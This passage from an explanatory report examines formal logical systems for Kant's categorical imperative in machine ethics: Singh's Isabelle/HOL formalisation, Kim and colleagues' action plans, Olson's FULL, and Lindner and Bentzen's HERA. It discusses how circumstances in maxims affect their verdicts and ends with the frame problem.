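Singh's system uses deontic logic, which has a symbol for obligation. Singh chose José Carmo and Andrew Jones's version, which is "dyadic", meaning that the symbol has two places. O{A|B} means that A is obligatory in context B. For example, a driver has no general duty to pull over, but does have one when an ambulance is coming up behind.

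The computer scientist Christoph Benzmüller and colleagues had already built this logic in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks proofs step by step and can run other programs to search for proofs. Singh added about 100 lines, including the Formula of Universal Law as a new axiom. Nitpick, a tool that looks for small counterexamples, found a case in the original logic where the formula is false, so the axiom does not already follow from that logic. Nitpick also found a case where all the axioms are true, so they do not contradict one another.

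### Singh's definitions

The logic works with "worlds", meaning complete ways that things might be. A sentence such as "it is raining" is true at some worlds and false at others. In the triple (C, A, G), Singh treats the circumstance C and the goal G as sentences of this kind. The act A needs a person to complete it, because "falsely promises to repay a loan" is neither true nor false until we say who does it. For a maxim M and a person *s*, the main definitions are as follows, and each formula has to hold at every world:

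- **Willing:** C → A(*s*). Whenever the circumstances hold, *s* does the act.
- **Effective:** (C → A(*s*)) ↔ G. The goal comes about if *s* wills the maxim, and not otherwise.
- **Not universalisable:** (everyone wills M) → (M is not effective for *s*). Wherever everyone wills the maxim, it does not work for *s*.
- **Well-formed:** ¬(C → G) and ¬(C → A(*s*)). In Singh's words, the circumstances "do not contain the act and goal".

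Under the axiom, a person may not act on a well-formed maxim that is not universalisable for them. This puts the practical contradiction reading into symbols.

Singh added well-formedness after finding that the axiom leads to a contradiction if it also covers maxims such as "When I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast to eat breakfast". Kantians had not discussed this point, and Singh offers it as an example of how a proof checker can help philosophers. The condition does not exclude names or birthdays, since being called John Doe does not entail lying or getting money.

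### The proof that lying is prohibited

Singh defines a lie as a maxim whose act is knowingly saying something false and whose goal requires somebody to believe it. The argument then runs:

1. Suppose everyone wills the maxim in a world where its circumstances hold. Then everyone says the false thing.
2. If everyone says a particular false thing, nobody believes it. Singh calls this the "convention of trust".
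3. The goal requires somebody to believe it, so the goal fails.
4. The liar wills the maxim but does not get the goal, so the maxim is not effective.
5. The maxim is therefore not universalisable, and the axiom prohibits it.

A joke also involves saying something false, but its goal is to amuse, which does not require anyone to believe what is said. Step 3 therefore does not apply, and Singh's program classifies joking as permissible. Korsgaard had distinguished jokes from lies in the same way.

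The proof also assumes that the circumstances hold at every world, which Singh calls a technical detail. The proof needs this assumption because logicians count "if C, then A" as true wherever C is false. Without it, everyone in a world where nobody was short of money would automatically count as willing the false promise.

This argument is valid, but the published proof does not use it. In an Isabelle proof, the author lists the assumptions each step relies on, and Singh never lists the convention of trust, or even the assumption that the maxim is a lie. The steps rely only on the maxim's three-part form, its well-formedness, the assumption that the circumstances hold, and the axiom, so the same steps would prove that honest work is prohibited.

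The formula for well-formedness is at fault. It requires "If C, then G" to be false at every world. Since that conditional is false only where C is true and G is false, the circumstances must hold everywhere and the goal must be achieved nowhere. The formula also requires that *s* never does the act. No world then exists in which everyone wills the maxim, so it is trivially true that the maxim fails wherever everyone wills it. Every well-formed maxim therefore counts as not universalisable, and the axiom prohibits it. This includes the joke, so the program can prove the joke permissible only if the assumptions about it contradict one another. These conclusions are an original inference from the published definitions and proofs, and Singh does not draw them.

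The definition is easy to repair. It should require only that C is true and G false at *some* world, and that C is true and *s* does not act at *some* world. This matches Singh's description in words, and the five-step argument then works and uses all its assumptions. Somebody would have to check again that the axiom is consistent, since well-formedness was meant to ensure its consistency. The discussion of John Doe below assumes the repaired definition.

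### Eight tests and Kroy's formalisation

Singh also ran eight tests of how well a formal system matches Kantian ethics, and used them to compare the new system with the original logic, which has no Kantian axiom, and with a partial formalisation that the philosopher Moshe Kroy published in 1976. Kroy never turned his version into a program, so Singh wrote it in Isabelle.

| Test | Original logic | Kroy | Singh |
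|---|---|---|---|
| The formula adds something to the original logic | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| An obligation for one person is an obligation for everyone | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Obligations never contradict each other | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| A duty to do A and B is the same as a duty to do A and a duty to do B | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Prohibits acts that not everyone can do at once | Fails | Fails | Passes |
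| Evaluates maxims, not just acts | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Can prohibit acts that depend on a convention, such as false promising | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Can prohibit acts that do not, such as murder | Fails | Fails | Passes |

Kroy's central idea is that if an act is permissible for one person, it is permissible for everyone. Olson considers the resulting system closer to the golden rule than to Kant. The system has no place for a goal, so it cannot represent a self-defeating plan. It stops John Doe from claiming a privilege for himself alone, but he could reply that he would let anyone named John Doe lie.

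Singh's system clearly represents more of Kant's theory than Kroy's does, but the tests are weak evidence that its verdicts are right. Three of them check whether the system can prohibit something, and a system that prohibits every well-formed maxim would pass those. None of the tests checks whether the system permits an innocent maxim or prohibits a tailored one.

### What the circumstance clause does

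If C is true at every world, "if C, then *p* does A" is equivalent to "*p* does A". The definitions of willing, effectiveness and universalisability then work as if the maxim had no circumstances. Two well-formed maxims with the same act and goal therefore get the same verdict, unless somebody adds a factual assumption that mentions the circumstance.

Singh says in a footnote that the tailored maxim of lying for easy money "when my name is John Doe" passes the test, but it fails in the formal system. C is a sentence about the world, with no place for a person, so "my" has to refer to one fixed person, John Doe. Under the universalised maxim, if John Doe's name is John Doe, everyone lies. Nobody then believes anybody, and John Doe gets no money. In the footnote, only people called John Doe lie, which is the ordinary way to understand a universal law but not what the formula expresses. Singh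 does not mention the discrepancy, which is another of this report's own inferences from the definitions.

The system gets the right answer about John Doe for a bad reason, and the same feature gives wrong answers in other cases. For example, when the wheelchair user's maxim of parking in the bay beside the entrance becomes universal, people who can walk park there too. She then cannot get into the building, so the system rejects her maxim even though it is innocent.

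An obvious remedy, letting C vary from person to person as A already does, would allow both maxims to pass. The woman's would pass because only wheelchair users would park in the bay, and John Doe's because only people with his name would lie, as the footnote says.

The change also means the program can no longer prove that even an ordinary false promise defeats itself. The convention of trust covers only the case where *everyone* tells the same lie, but now only people who are short of money make false promises. The proof would need an added assumption about how many liars it takes to destroy trust. In the earlier loan example, that number depended on the interest rate.

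*Formalisation and Evaluation of Alan Gewirth's Proof* (Fuenmayor and Benzmüller, 2026) uses a version of the same logic that could express personal circumstances more naturally. It includes contexts like those the philosopher David Kaplan introduced to explain words such as "I", whose reference depends on who is speaking. With these contexts, "my name is John Doe" could be true for one person and false for another in the same possible world. The program would represent John Doe's maxim correctly, but it would still need a way to determine whether his name was morally relevant.

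In another Isabelle project, Diekmann (2023) tries to exclude some circumstances by a formal rule. *Einführung in Mathematische Modellierung mit Isabelle/HOL am Beispiel Philosophie*, an introduction to mathematical modelling in German, formalises a personal interpretation of the categorical imperative. This interpretation judges acts by their outcomes, and Diekmann accepts that this partly contradicts Kant. Its *Theory SchleierNichtwissen*, named after the German for Rawls's veil of ignorance, uses a hypothetical swap to define when a plan is well-formed. Two people swap places, along with all their properties, one of them carries out the plan in the other's place, and then they swap back. The plan is well-formed if the result is the same as if they had never swapped.

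This rule excludes "if I am Alice, do one thing; otherwise do another", because the plan picks out Alice herself. It allows plans that pick people out by their properties. *Theory SchleierNichtwissen* gives the example of expropriating everyone who owns more than I do, and calls this plan well-formed but morally questionable. If a liar swapped places with someone else, his birthday would move with him, so a plan that exempts people born on 29 February would also be well-formed, as would the plan to park in the bay when using a wheelchair. The rule is more precise than a ban on proper names, but it cannot distinguish a morally relevant property, such as using a wheelchair, from an irrelevant one, such as a birthday.

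### The murderer at the door

Singh also applies the system to the case of the murderer at the door, in which a murderer named Bill is looking for Sara. Critics of Kant argue that if everyone lied to murderers, murderers would ignore the answer and search the house. Following Korsgaard, Singh redescribes the householder's maxim as lying to a liar, because Bill is hiding his purpose.

Singh adds three factual assumptions to the circumstance that a murderer is at the door. The first is that protecting Sara requires Bill to believe she is out. The second is that Bill does not believe a statement he thinks is a lie. The third, which Singh calls the heaviest, is that once a maxim is universal, anyone who thinks another person believes its circumstances hold will expect that person to act on it.

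On these assumptions, Bill expects a lie only if he thinks the householder knows he is a murderer. The assumptions don't include that belief, so they don't show that the lie would fail. If we add that Bill knows he has been recognised, he expects the lie and searches the house, and the maxim fails. The verdict therefore depends on Korsgaard's redescription. In Singh's formal version, that redescription is made by leaving out an assumption about what Bill believes, since C contains only the fact that a murderer is at the door. Whoever enters the case can settle whether the householder may lie by including or omitting that assumption.

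The published proof relies on even less, using only the assumptions that the *murderer's* maxim is well-formed and that he is at the door in every world. Singh comments that the common-sense assumptions go unused because they are too weak to produce a prohibition. That could explain why the program fails to prove the lie wrong, but not how it proves the lie permissible from two assumptions about the murderer. The proof probably succeeds because these two assumptions contradict each other under the faulty definition of well-formedness, and anything follows from a contradiction.

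### Circumstances that depend on social context

Singh imagines an "ethics engine" with three parts. The first would translate a real situation into a maxim, the second would test the maxim, and the third would turn the verdict into an instruction. Singh built only the test, regards the translation as an open problem, and does not claim that the program can choose which circumstances to include in the maxim.

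The paper's example is a military drone that might bomb a weapons factory beside a hospital, where shrapnel would probably hurt civilians. In the maxim that Singh suggests, the circumstance is being at war, the act is to bomb "a factory next to a hospital", and the goal is a quick end to the war. This includes the hospital but leaves out the civilians, who are the reason the hospital matters. The hospital also makes no difference to the test as it stands. We ask whether the war would still end soon if everyone at war bombed such factories, which depends on how losing factories affects armies. If we delete "next to a hospital", we ask the same question about factories in general and will usually get the same answer. So a relevant circumstance has to be included in the maxim, and the test also needs some way for it to affect the verdict.

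Singh's other example is a man who wants to marry a man. His goal is to spend his life with the other man, and his circumstance is "when I am a man". Some critics of Kant say this maxim fails because if all men married men, there would be no more children. Singh reports that Kantians often change the circumstance to "when I love a man", which gives a maxim that everyone could act on. Singh says choosing this version requires knowing the social fact that people generally marry for love and not solely because of a partner's gender.

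The revised maxim is better mainly because the man is marrying for love, rather than because of what most people do. He would still be marrying for love if he lived somewhere where families arranged marriages for the sake of property. O'Neill's counterfactual question shows this directly, since he would not marry a man he did not love. It is also doubtful that the original maxim fails on the practical reading, since a falling birth rate would not stop him from spending his life with his husband.

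Social context matters more in the drone case. The drone's software needs to represent the facts that hospitals contain people who cannot easily leave and that combatants have long treated hospitals as protected. Singh suggests that future work might use rules of thumb for "moral closeness", or machine learning, to select such facts.

### Conditions as the agent's reasons

Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, avoid the main problem with Singh's C by attaching every condition to a person. They replace the maxim with an "action plan", which says that an agent will do something when certain reasons apply:

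C(*a*) ⇒ₐ A(*a*)

The arrow means that agent *a* regards C as justifying A, not that C logically implies A or causes *a* to act. Everything in C is supposed to be one of the agent's reasons, and C should be as general as those reasons allow.

In their example, someone sees watches on open display in a shop and steals one. The thief's reasons are that he would like an item on display and that he can get away with stealing it. The plan refers to "an item" instead of "a watch" because he would have taken a pen just as readily.

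The generalisation principle says that a plan is ethical only if the agent can rationally believe that the following is possible: everyone acts on the plan whenever the reasons apply to them, while the reasons still apply to the agent and the agent still acts. In the notation of Kim and colleagues, with ◇ₐ for "*a* can rationally believe" and P for "it is physically possible that", this is

◇ₐ P(∀*x* (C(*x*) ⇒ₓ A(*x*)) ∧ C(*a*) ∧ A(*a*)).

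If everyone stole when they could get away with it, shops would install security and the thief could no longer expect to get away with it. One of his reasons would be gone, so the plan fails.

Kim and colleagues use the formula to state what ethics requires to be true, then rely on evidence to show whether it is. For the theft, researchers could ask shop owners what they would do if stealing became widespread. For a plan to use an ambulance's siren whenever this would save time, they could find out whether drivers would start ignoring sirens. Kim and colleagues use logical notation without defining a full deductive system, so no program proves these verdicts the way Isabelle is meant to prove Singh's.

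The verdict on the thief is open to doubt, because his plan tells people to steal only when they can get away with it. In a world of guarded shops, everyone could follow that plan by waiting until a guard looked away, and it is physically possible for the thief to find such a moment. Wieland's slave-owners rescued their maxim by adding the same condition. Kim and colleagues need to say that the thief cannot reasonably *expect* to get away with it, which is a stronger requirement than the formula contains.

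John Doe's maxim becomes the plan "if I need money, am called John Doe and can get a loan by promising to repay it, I will promise falsely". The conditions now apply to each person separately, so if the plan is universalised, only people with his name will lie. Lenders still lend, his reasons still apply, and he can rationally believe all this. The tailored plan therefore passes the formula's test.

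The plan fails only because its conditions are required to be his reasons for acting. He would have lied whatever his name was, so his name does not belong in the plan, and without it the plan is an ordinary false promise. The wheelchair stays in the plan of the woman who parks in the bay, because she would not park there if she could walk. The requirement gives the right result in both cases.

*Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics* (Hooker and Kim, 2018) had already stated the requirement more precisely. An agent's conditions for an act must be jointly sufficient, and each must be necessary. The plan must also be "maximal", so if C ⇒ A is an agent's plan, the same act with a narrower set of conditions is not also their plan.

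Their example is an ambulance driver with no patient who turns on the siren because he is late to meet his boss and the traffic is heavy. Few drivers are in this position, so the narrow plan passes. But he would also have used the siren to collect his children from day care. His real reasons are that being on time is important, that he will otherwise be late, and that he believes he can get away with it. If every ambulance driver acted on those reasons, the city would crack down.

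This requirement is O'Neill's counterfactual test in logical notation, and it has the same limits. Someone who really believes that people born on 29 February may cheat lenders has a maximal plan, and it passes the test. Kim and colleagues have a partial answer, because generalisation is only one of their three principles. A plan must also produce at least as much total benefit as any permissible alternative, and must not interfere with other people's ethical plans without their informed consent. The lender might well have a complaint under one of these two principles, but the generalisation principle would still not rule out the plan.

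The requirement is also difficult to apply to a machine. Hooker and Kim treat the human programmer as the agent because they do not think machines are autonomous in the full sense, and Kim and colleagues treat the designer of a self-driving vehicle's software as its driver. Suppose a designer writes a rule that turns on the siren when an ambulance is late for a meeting at head office. An engineer can read the rule and see when it applies, but cannot tell from the code whether the designer would have been just as willing to write it for day care. Somebody has to ask the designer, who may have a motive to give the narrower answer.

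Stating one's reasons honestly does not settle every case either. The father who would lie to a lender only to pay for his child's treatment has already stated his reasons in full, but Kim and colleagues would have researchers find out whether lending could survive if every parent in his position lied. The verdict would still depend on how common the disease is.

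## Logical systems that leave circumstances out of the maxim

People who tailor a maxim usually put the extra detail in its circumstance clause, so one remedy is to remove the clause. Olson did this in April 2026 with the Formula of the Universal Law Logic (FULL), in which a maxim has only an action and a purpose. Olson omits context because it invites tailoring, but agrees that it matters in moral reasoning and hopes to find a safe way to restore it.

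Olson wants machines to reach moral judgements without a list of rules such as "do not harm". Such rules leave out the agent's purpose, so a program that follows them can't distinguish a firm that reduces pollution out of duty from one that does it for publicity. Someone also has to foresee every exception to them. The only moral rule in FULL is the Formula of Universal Law, and Olson intends a program to need nothing more than this rule and ordinary knowledge about the world.

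### Maxims with an action and a purpose

Olson's example is Karli, who wants to travel and considers getting the money from her friend Jan by falsely promising to repay it. Her maxim is

For(Does(karli, falsePromise(jan)), HasTravelMoney(karli)).

FULL adds six rules to ordinary logic, which amount to the following:

1. If an act causes a result, then whenever the agent does the act, the result comes about.
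2. Nobody wills something and also wills its opposite.
3. If one thing implies another, anyone who wills the first wills the second.
4. Willing anything at all has preconditions, such as being alive.
5. Anyone who acts on a maxim does the act and wills the purpose.
6. If someone acts on a maxim, the act causes the purpose.

The last rule assumes that agents are rational and so choose acts that really are means to their ends.

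To universalise a maxim, we replace the names in it with variables. The agent, and anyone or anything named in the purpose, become "every" (∀). Names that appear only in the action become "some" (∃). Karli's maxim turns into

∀*a*₁: Wills(*a*₁, HasTravelMoney(*a*₁)) → ∃*a*₂: Does(*a*₁, falsePromise(*a*₂)).

In this universal law, everyone who wills to have travel money makes a false promise to somebody, not necessarily Jan. The purpose now determines who acts on the law, as "when strapped for cash" did in Singh's triple. Karli may act on her maxim if and only if she can will both the maxim and its universal law without contradiction, given the background facts.

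### The false promise

For this case Olson supplies three background facts:

- **B1:** Somebody other than Karli wills to have travel money.
- **B2:** Promising to repay gets a person travel money only if the other person believes the promise.
- **B3:** People believe such promises only if nobody makes false ones.

The proof then runs:

1. Karli wills the universal law. By B1, someone else wants travel money, so she wills a world in which somebody makes a false promise.
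2. By B3, nobody in that world believes promises, and so by B2 promising doesn't get anyone travel money. By rule 3, Karli wills this too, including that her own promise to Jan will not get her the money.
3. Karli also wills her maxim. By rules 3 and 6, she wills that her promise to Jan *will* get her the money.
4. Rule 2 does not allow her to will both, so the maxim is impermissible.

Unlike Singh's published proof, this one uses its assumptions about trust. But B3 is far too strong, because it lets a single false promise by anyone, including Karli, end all belief in promises. By rule 5, willing her maxim already involves willing that she makes a false promise. B3 and B2 then imply that the promise will not work, so she contradicts herself before her maxim is universalised. Olson does not draw this inference from the published rules; it is original to this report. It means that the proof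 does not capture Kant's point that a false promise works until everyone makes one.

B3 also rules out honest borrowing. If the background facts include a single false promise by anyone, nobody believes promises, so a person who intends to repay cannot get a loan by promising to. Olson acknowledges that promising survives occasional abuse, and that a logic limited to "all" and "some" can't express this. Future versions are to include quantifiers such as "few" and "most". The false promise proof would then need many other people who want travel money instead of one, and somebody would have to decide how many people can make false promises before the loan market fails.

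### Murder and refusing to help

Olson's second case formalises Korsgaard's example of a job candidate who murders a rival. Karli's purpose in murdering Jan is to be hired over her and hold the job securely. The background facts are that murdering a rival brings a secure job only if nobody murders you, and that somebody else wants to be hired over Karli. Under the universal law, everyone murders the people they want to be hired over, so that other person murders Karli. Karli therefore wills both that her plan will succeed and that it will fail.

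This proof depends on how Karli words her purpose. Jan's name appears in "be hired over Jan", so it becomes "every" in the universal law, and everyone murders all their rivals. If Karli's purpose were just to hold the job securely, Jan's name would appear only in the action, and the universal law would be that everyone who wants a secure job murders *somebody*. It would no longer follow that anybody murders Karli, so the proof would fail, even though Karli would still be murdering Jan.

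The third maxim is never to help others, in order to have time for leisure. Olson assumes that everyone wants leisure and that nobody can live without some help, since people need care as infants and when they are ill. If everyone who wants leisure refuses to help, nobody helps Karli, so she wills a world in which she is not alive. But by rule 4 she has to be alive to will anything.

In the first two cases, the contradiction concerns the maxim's own purpose, while in the third it concerns something that any agent must will. Olson uses this difference to define contradictions in conception and in the will, and so to separate perfect from imperfect duties, which Singh's system does not do. Olson also derives a duty to help someone. However, FULL defines an obligation by reversing the action and keeping the purpose, so the formula literally obliges Karli to help someone *in order to have leisure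 time*, which is odd for a logic designed to assess people's reasons.

### How circumstances come back

FULL replaces John Doe's name with a variable, so he can't exempt himself by name. But it keeps details that are part of a predicate. Suppose Karli wants to visit Tristan da Cunha, a remote island in the South Atlantic. If her purpose is HasMoneyToVisit(karli, tristan), the island also becomes a variable, and everyone who wants to travel anywhere makes false promises. If it is HasTristanMoney(karli), only the few who want to go to Tristan da Cunha do. In a version of FULL with "most", lenders would hardly notice these few, and the maxim would pass. Olson's own predicate, HasTravelMoney, already limits the universal law to people who want to travel. Similarly, the action "falsePromise" includes the fact that Karli doesn't mean to repay.

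Relevant circumstances have to enter the system in the same way. The wheelchair user's innocent maxim about the parking bay fails here if its circumstance is left out, as it did in Singh's system. Someone could make it pass by renaming the action "park with a disabled permit", but a liar could also rename an action to make a maxim of lying pass.

Circumstances can also enter through the background facts. Olson admits that assuming someone else shares Karli's purpose is a strong assumption, and defends it by saying that she can never be completely certain that nobody does. But her uncertainty doesn't show that such a person exists. Suppose Karli murders a neighbour to stop him playing the drums, and she is so quiet that nobody wants to silence her. Even if everyone murdered noisy neighbours, nobody would murder her for that reason, so this argument would yield no contradiction.

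Olson adds a default rule that any maxim the system cannot prove permissible is impermissible. But the system counts a maxim as permissible when it can derive no contradiction from the facts it has, so a program with no facts about rival candidates would permit the murder.

Adding facts can also cause problems. In ordinary logic, every statement implies any true statement, so if rule 3 covers background facts, as it does in Olson's proofs, anyone who wills anything wills all of those facts. If one of them is that Karli does not have travel money, she wills not to have it, and she also wills to have it, since that is her purpose. FULL cannot express "not yet", so this is a contradiction, and it would make her plan impermissible even if she meant to earn the money by honest work. This is also the report's own inference from the rules. Olson's method can permit honest work only if the background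 facts leave out Karli's lack of money, the circumstance that Singh's standard maxim includes.

One repair would be to let agents carry general laws, such as how trust works, into the imagined world, but not particular facts. However, the murder proof needs the particular fact that a rival exists, so somebody still has to choose which facts to include.

### The surgeon's patient

Olson's best illustration of why purposes matter compares murder with surgery. If Karli cuts Jan with a knife to murder her, Karli's maxim fails. If Karli is a surgeon and cuts into Jan, a willing patient, to save her life, the maxim passes, because such operations would still save lives if every surgeon performed them. A rule against harm would need an exception for surgery, but FULL gives the right verdict without one.

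This argument doesn't depend on the word "willing". Cutting into an *unwilling* patient can also save her life, and can still do so when every surgeon does it, unless we add that people would then avoid hospitals. The patient's consent is a circumstance, and most people would think it settles whether the surgeon may operate. It can affect FULL's result only if someone makes it part of the action, as in "cut a consenting patient", or finds a background fact that makes operating without consent self-defeating.

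Olson accepts that FULL assumes properly specified maxims, and calls this "a sincere limitation". When Karli murders Jan, she also "destroys a collection of cells", and a maxim that describes the act that way might pass. Olson cites Oedipus for the same point, and concedes that choosing descriptions probably still requires moral intuition, so FULL may reduce, but not eliminate, the need for people to supply that intuition.

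### A causal model of the Humanity formula

Lindner and Bentzen (2018) took a different approach in *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative*, where they formalised the Humanity formula. They wanted a definite procedure that a robot could use, not a correct interpretation of Kant. They implemented the procedure in HERA, a software library for ethical reasoning.

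HERA does not test a maxim. Instead, a person called the modeller describes the situation by listing:

- the available actions, and the goals of each
- the background conditions
- the possible consequences, with an equation for what brings each one about
- the people involved
- which actions and consequences affect which people, each marked + or −

Circumstances could obviously be included here among the background conditions. In one example, the equation for a light sets it to on if someone presses the switch and the bulb is not broken.

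In this model, one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. An action treats someone as an *end* if at least one of its goals affects them positively and none affects them negatively. Lindner and Bentzen offer two definitions of treating someone as a *means*. Under the narrow definition, an action treats someone as a means if something that helps bring about a goal affects them. The broad definition requires only that the action or any of its consequences affects them. An action is permissible if everyone it treats as a means is also treated as an end.

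In their version of the false promise, Bob borrows $100 from Alice, intending never to repay it. The action is "borrow", and its only consequence is that Bob keeps the money forever, which is also his goal. The modeller marks both the action and the consequence as positive (+) for Bob and negative (−) for Alice. Borrowing affects Alice and brings about the goal, so Bob treats her as a means on either definition. His goal affects her negatively, so he does not treat her as an end, and the action is impermissible.

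This verdict does not depend on how many other people borrow dishonestly, so a rare birthday would not help Bob. But the model contains neither a promise nor a lie. If Alice had cheerfully given Bob the money, the modeller could use the same action, consequence and goal, and the fraud and the gift would differ in the model only by Alice's sign, − for the fraud and + for the gift.

### Consent

Kant explained the false promise by saying that the lender "cannot possibly consent" to what the borrower is doing. Kleingeld, in *How to Use Someone ‘Merely as a Means’*, argues that using people merely as means is using them without making this conditional, as a matter of principle, on their genuine consent to being used in that way. It is not enough that they happen to agree. A dictator who forces prisoners into dangerous experiments uses even a willing prisoner merely as a means, because she would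 have gone ahead without his consent.

Lindner and Bentzen's definitions leave out consent, which affects their verdicts. Suppose a stranger freely gives a kidney to save a patient. The operation harms the donor and the goal is the patient's survival, so the surgeon treats the donor as a means and not as an end, unless the modeller decides that the patient's survival is also good for the donor. Now suppose a surgeon amputates a man's leg to save his life, even though the man has refused the operation. The goal affects him positively, so the amputation is permissible under these definitions.

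The definitions are also demanding in everyday cases. Lindner and Bentzen say that a taxi passenger must have the driver's earnings among her goals. For Kleingeld, the passenger needs the driver's agreement to take her and must be prepared to find another way home if he refuses.

Kleingeld's account suggests how a logic like Olson's could include consent without putting circumstances back into the maxim. On her reading of Kant, the consent condition need not appear in each maxim, because it applies to all of a person's reasoning about using others. A programmer could add it as a fixed rule, which a liar could not avoid by tailoring the maxim. The rule would not protect the man who refuses an amputation, since Kleingeld does not count saving someone's life for their own sake as using them. A program would also need to judge whether consent was genuine, which depends on what the person knew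 and whether anyone had manipulated them.

### Deciding who is affected, and how

Olson objects that Lindner and Bentzen rest moral evaluation on an "informal and subjective notion of affect". Much of their argument does depend on the signs they use to mark how an outcome affects someone. In their model of suicide, Bob wants to escape from pain, but they enter his goal as "dead" and give it no sign, since a dead man cannot benefit. They conclude that suicide is impermissible. A modeller who entered the goal as "free of pain", marked + for Bob, would get the opposite verdict.

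The signs also don't show how large a benefit or harm is. If a mother binds her daughter's feet so that the girl will marry well, the modeller can mark the binding − and the marriage +. The goal benefits the girl, so the binding is permissible, for the same reason that amputating a leg to save a life is. A critic could make it impermissible by listing "small feet" as a further goal and marking it −, but the mother would mark it +.

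The choice between definitions also affects the verdict in the trolley problem, where someone can pull a lever to divert a runaway tram from five people to one. Bentzen and Lindner (2017) explain in *A Formalization of Kant’s Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative*, a shorter version of the work, that pulling the lever is permissible on the narrow definition, because the one person's death does not help to save the five, but impermissible on the broad one. The same is true of the indifferent pumper, because the deaths in the house do not help him earn his wages. Bentzen and Lindner leave the modeller to decide which definition suits an application.

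Neither definition requires anyone to help others. If Bob lets Alice drown, he isn't using her as a means, so Lindner and Bentzen add a principle that people should choose the permissible action whose goals benefit the most people. They could not find a satisfactory model of Kant's duty to develop one's talents.

Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues brought circumstances back more explicitly in *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts*, which extended HERA. They found that users struggled to specify the goals of each action, so their program infers these goals from the system's overall goals and the causal equations. They also added "guard formulas", which change the model when some condition holds. In their smart home example, the guard "night" adds a − to the residents' being awake. Guards are useful, but whoever writes one has to know which conditions matter. A nurse who works nights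 and sleeps in the afternoon would need a different guard.

### What each system takes as given

| System | What someone must supply | Where a circumstance can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Singh | Circumstances, act and goal, plus assumptions about trust | In its own clause, though it affects the verdict only with further factual assumptions |
| Olson | Act and purpose, the vocabulary for both, and background facts | In the vocabulary or the background facts |
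| Lindner and Bentzen | Actions, causes, goals, people, signs and a definition of "means" | In the background conditions, the signs or the choice of goals |

If a father lies to a lender to pay for his child's treatment, the verdict under a repaired version of Singh's or Olson's system depends on how many other parents would do the same. Under Lindner and Bentzen's system, the lie is impermissible however rare the disease is, because the lender loses money and nothing in the father's goal benefits the lender.

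But suppose the father also means to send the lender a box of chocolates, and the modeller lists this as a second goal. Now one of his goals benefits the lender and none harms her, because her loss is not itself a goal. The father therefore counts as treating her as an end, and the lie becomes permissible. A swindler's lie could become permissible in the same way if he described his goal as a holiday instead of as keeping the lender's money, and he might sincerely intend to send the chocolates.

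## Why the choice of circumstances is hard to reduce to rules

Someone had to tell each of these programs which facts to consider. That step is hard to automate by giving the program a long list of features and some rules for picking out the relevant ones. The features combine in a huge number of ways, applying a rule for choosing among them takes judgement, almost anything can turn out to matter, and a new fact can overturn a conclusion that was reasonable without it.

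### The number of possible clauses

Suppose the list has *n* yes-or-no features, such as "the speaker is short of money" and "the listener is armed". A circumstance clause can require each feature, exclude it or leave it unmentioned, so there are 3ⁿ possible clauses. Two features give nine clauses, and twenty give about 3.5 billion. A program that tested one maxim a second would take about 110 years to test them all.

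A person deciding what to do can ignore most of these clauses because they are false of her situation. If she is short of money, she can mention that or leave it out, but she cannot truthfully say that she isn't. That leaves 2²⁰ clauses, about a million, which the same program could test in 12 days and a thousand such programs in under 20 minutes. The number alone is therefore no great obstacle for a list of this length. But some of the million maxims would pass and others would fail, all for the same act, and a faster computer would not resolve that conflict.

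The program therefore needs a filter, and the simple ones work badly. If it prefers the shortest clause, a surgeon would test "cut into a patient to save her life", which omits whether the patient consented. If it prefers the longest, it keeps the liar's birthday. Keeping a feature only if it changes the verdict also works badly, although it seems more promising. This test would keep the liar's being born on 29 February, which changes the verdict on a false promise, and drop the hospital in Singh's drone example, which does not change the verdict. A filter that checks features one at a time also misses those that matter only in combination. In Dancy's example, the injustice of a conviction bears on whether causing pain is wrong only if the pain is a punishment.

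Real situations have far more than twenty features, so limits on computing do matter in practice. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) uses complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory they take to solve, to examine which ethical problems a machine could handle. *Bounded Morality* (Kanwal, Tran and Mineault, 2026) describes a trade-off between "moral breadth", the range of entities an agent treats as relevant, and "moral depth", the reasoning needed to work out how they affect one another. An agent with limited resources can extend one only by reducing the other. This limit is a good reason to leave some circumstances out, but it does not settle whether to leave out the birthday or the hospital.

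### Rules for applying rules

A moral filter would do better, such as Timmons's rule that a maxim should mention all and only the features that bear on people's humanity. But Kant gave a reason to doubt that rules are enough. In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), he argued that a second rule could explain how to decide whether something falls under the first, but someone would then have to apply the second, and so on. He concluded that judgement is "a peculiar talent which can be practised only, and cannot be taught". He thought a doctor or a judge may know many excellent rules and still misapply them.

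Suppose a program follows Timmons's rule and has to determine whether a lender's wealth belongs in the borrower's maxim. Its programmer adds a second rule that a loss bears on someone's humanity if it takes away something she needs. The program must then determine whether this lender needs the money. A third rule could define being in need as having less than a month's rent in the bank. The program can check that without a further rule, but the answer can be wrong. A lender with two months' rent may be saving for an operation, and one with an empty account may own three houses.

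In a machine, the regress of rules for applying rules can end. Kant's argument shows that something other than a rule has to apply the rules, and in a computer the circuits do this, carrying out each instruction without consulting another. But every term in the rules then has to be defined by things the program can measure, and no short list of measurements matches "need" or "deceive". We can see that the rule about rent goes wrong for the owner of three houses only because we can already judge need without that rule.

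### The frame problem

Researchers in artificial intelligence met a related difficulty in 1969, when John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes were trying to describe the effects of actions in logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* illustrates it with the rules that painting an object changes its colour and moving it changes its position. Suppose someone paints an object blue and then moves it from the house to the garden. The rules imply that it is in the garden, but not that it is still blue, because they don't rule out that moving it changed its colour. A programmer can add "frame axioms", which state that moving an object doesn't change its colour and painting it doesn't change its position. But most actions leave most properties unchanged, so 100 actions and 1,000 properties would need nearly 100,000 axioms.

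Logicians have more or less solved this technical problem, using logics that let a program assume that an action changes nothing unless there is evidence that it does. Philosophers took up the wider question of how anyone works out what an action does affect. A robot that takes a cup from a cupboard has to update its record of where the cup is. If there was a spoon in the cup, it has to update the spoon's location too, but it can leave its record of the teapot alone. Checking every record would take too long, and checking only the relevant ones requires knowing which they are. Which records are relevant depends on the task. A robot making tea needs to register that it can now fill the cup, while one cleaning the cupboard needs to register that the shelf is bare.

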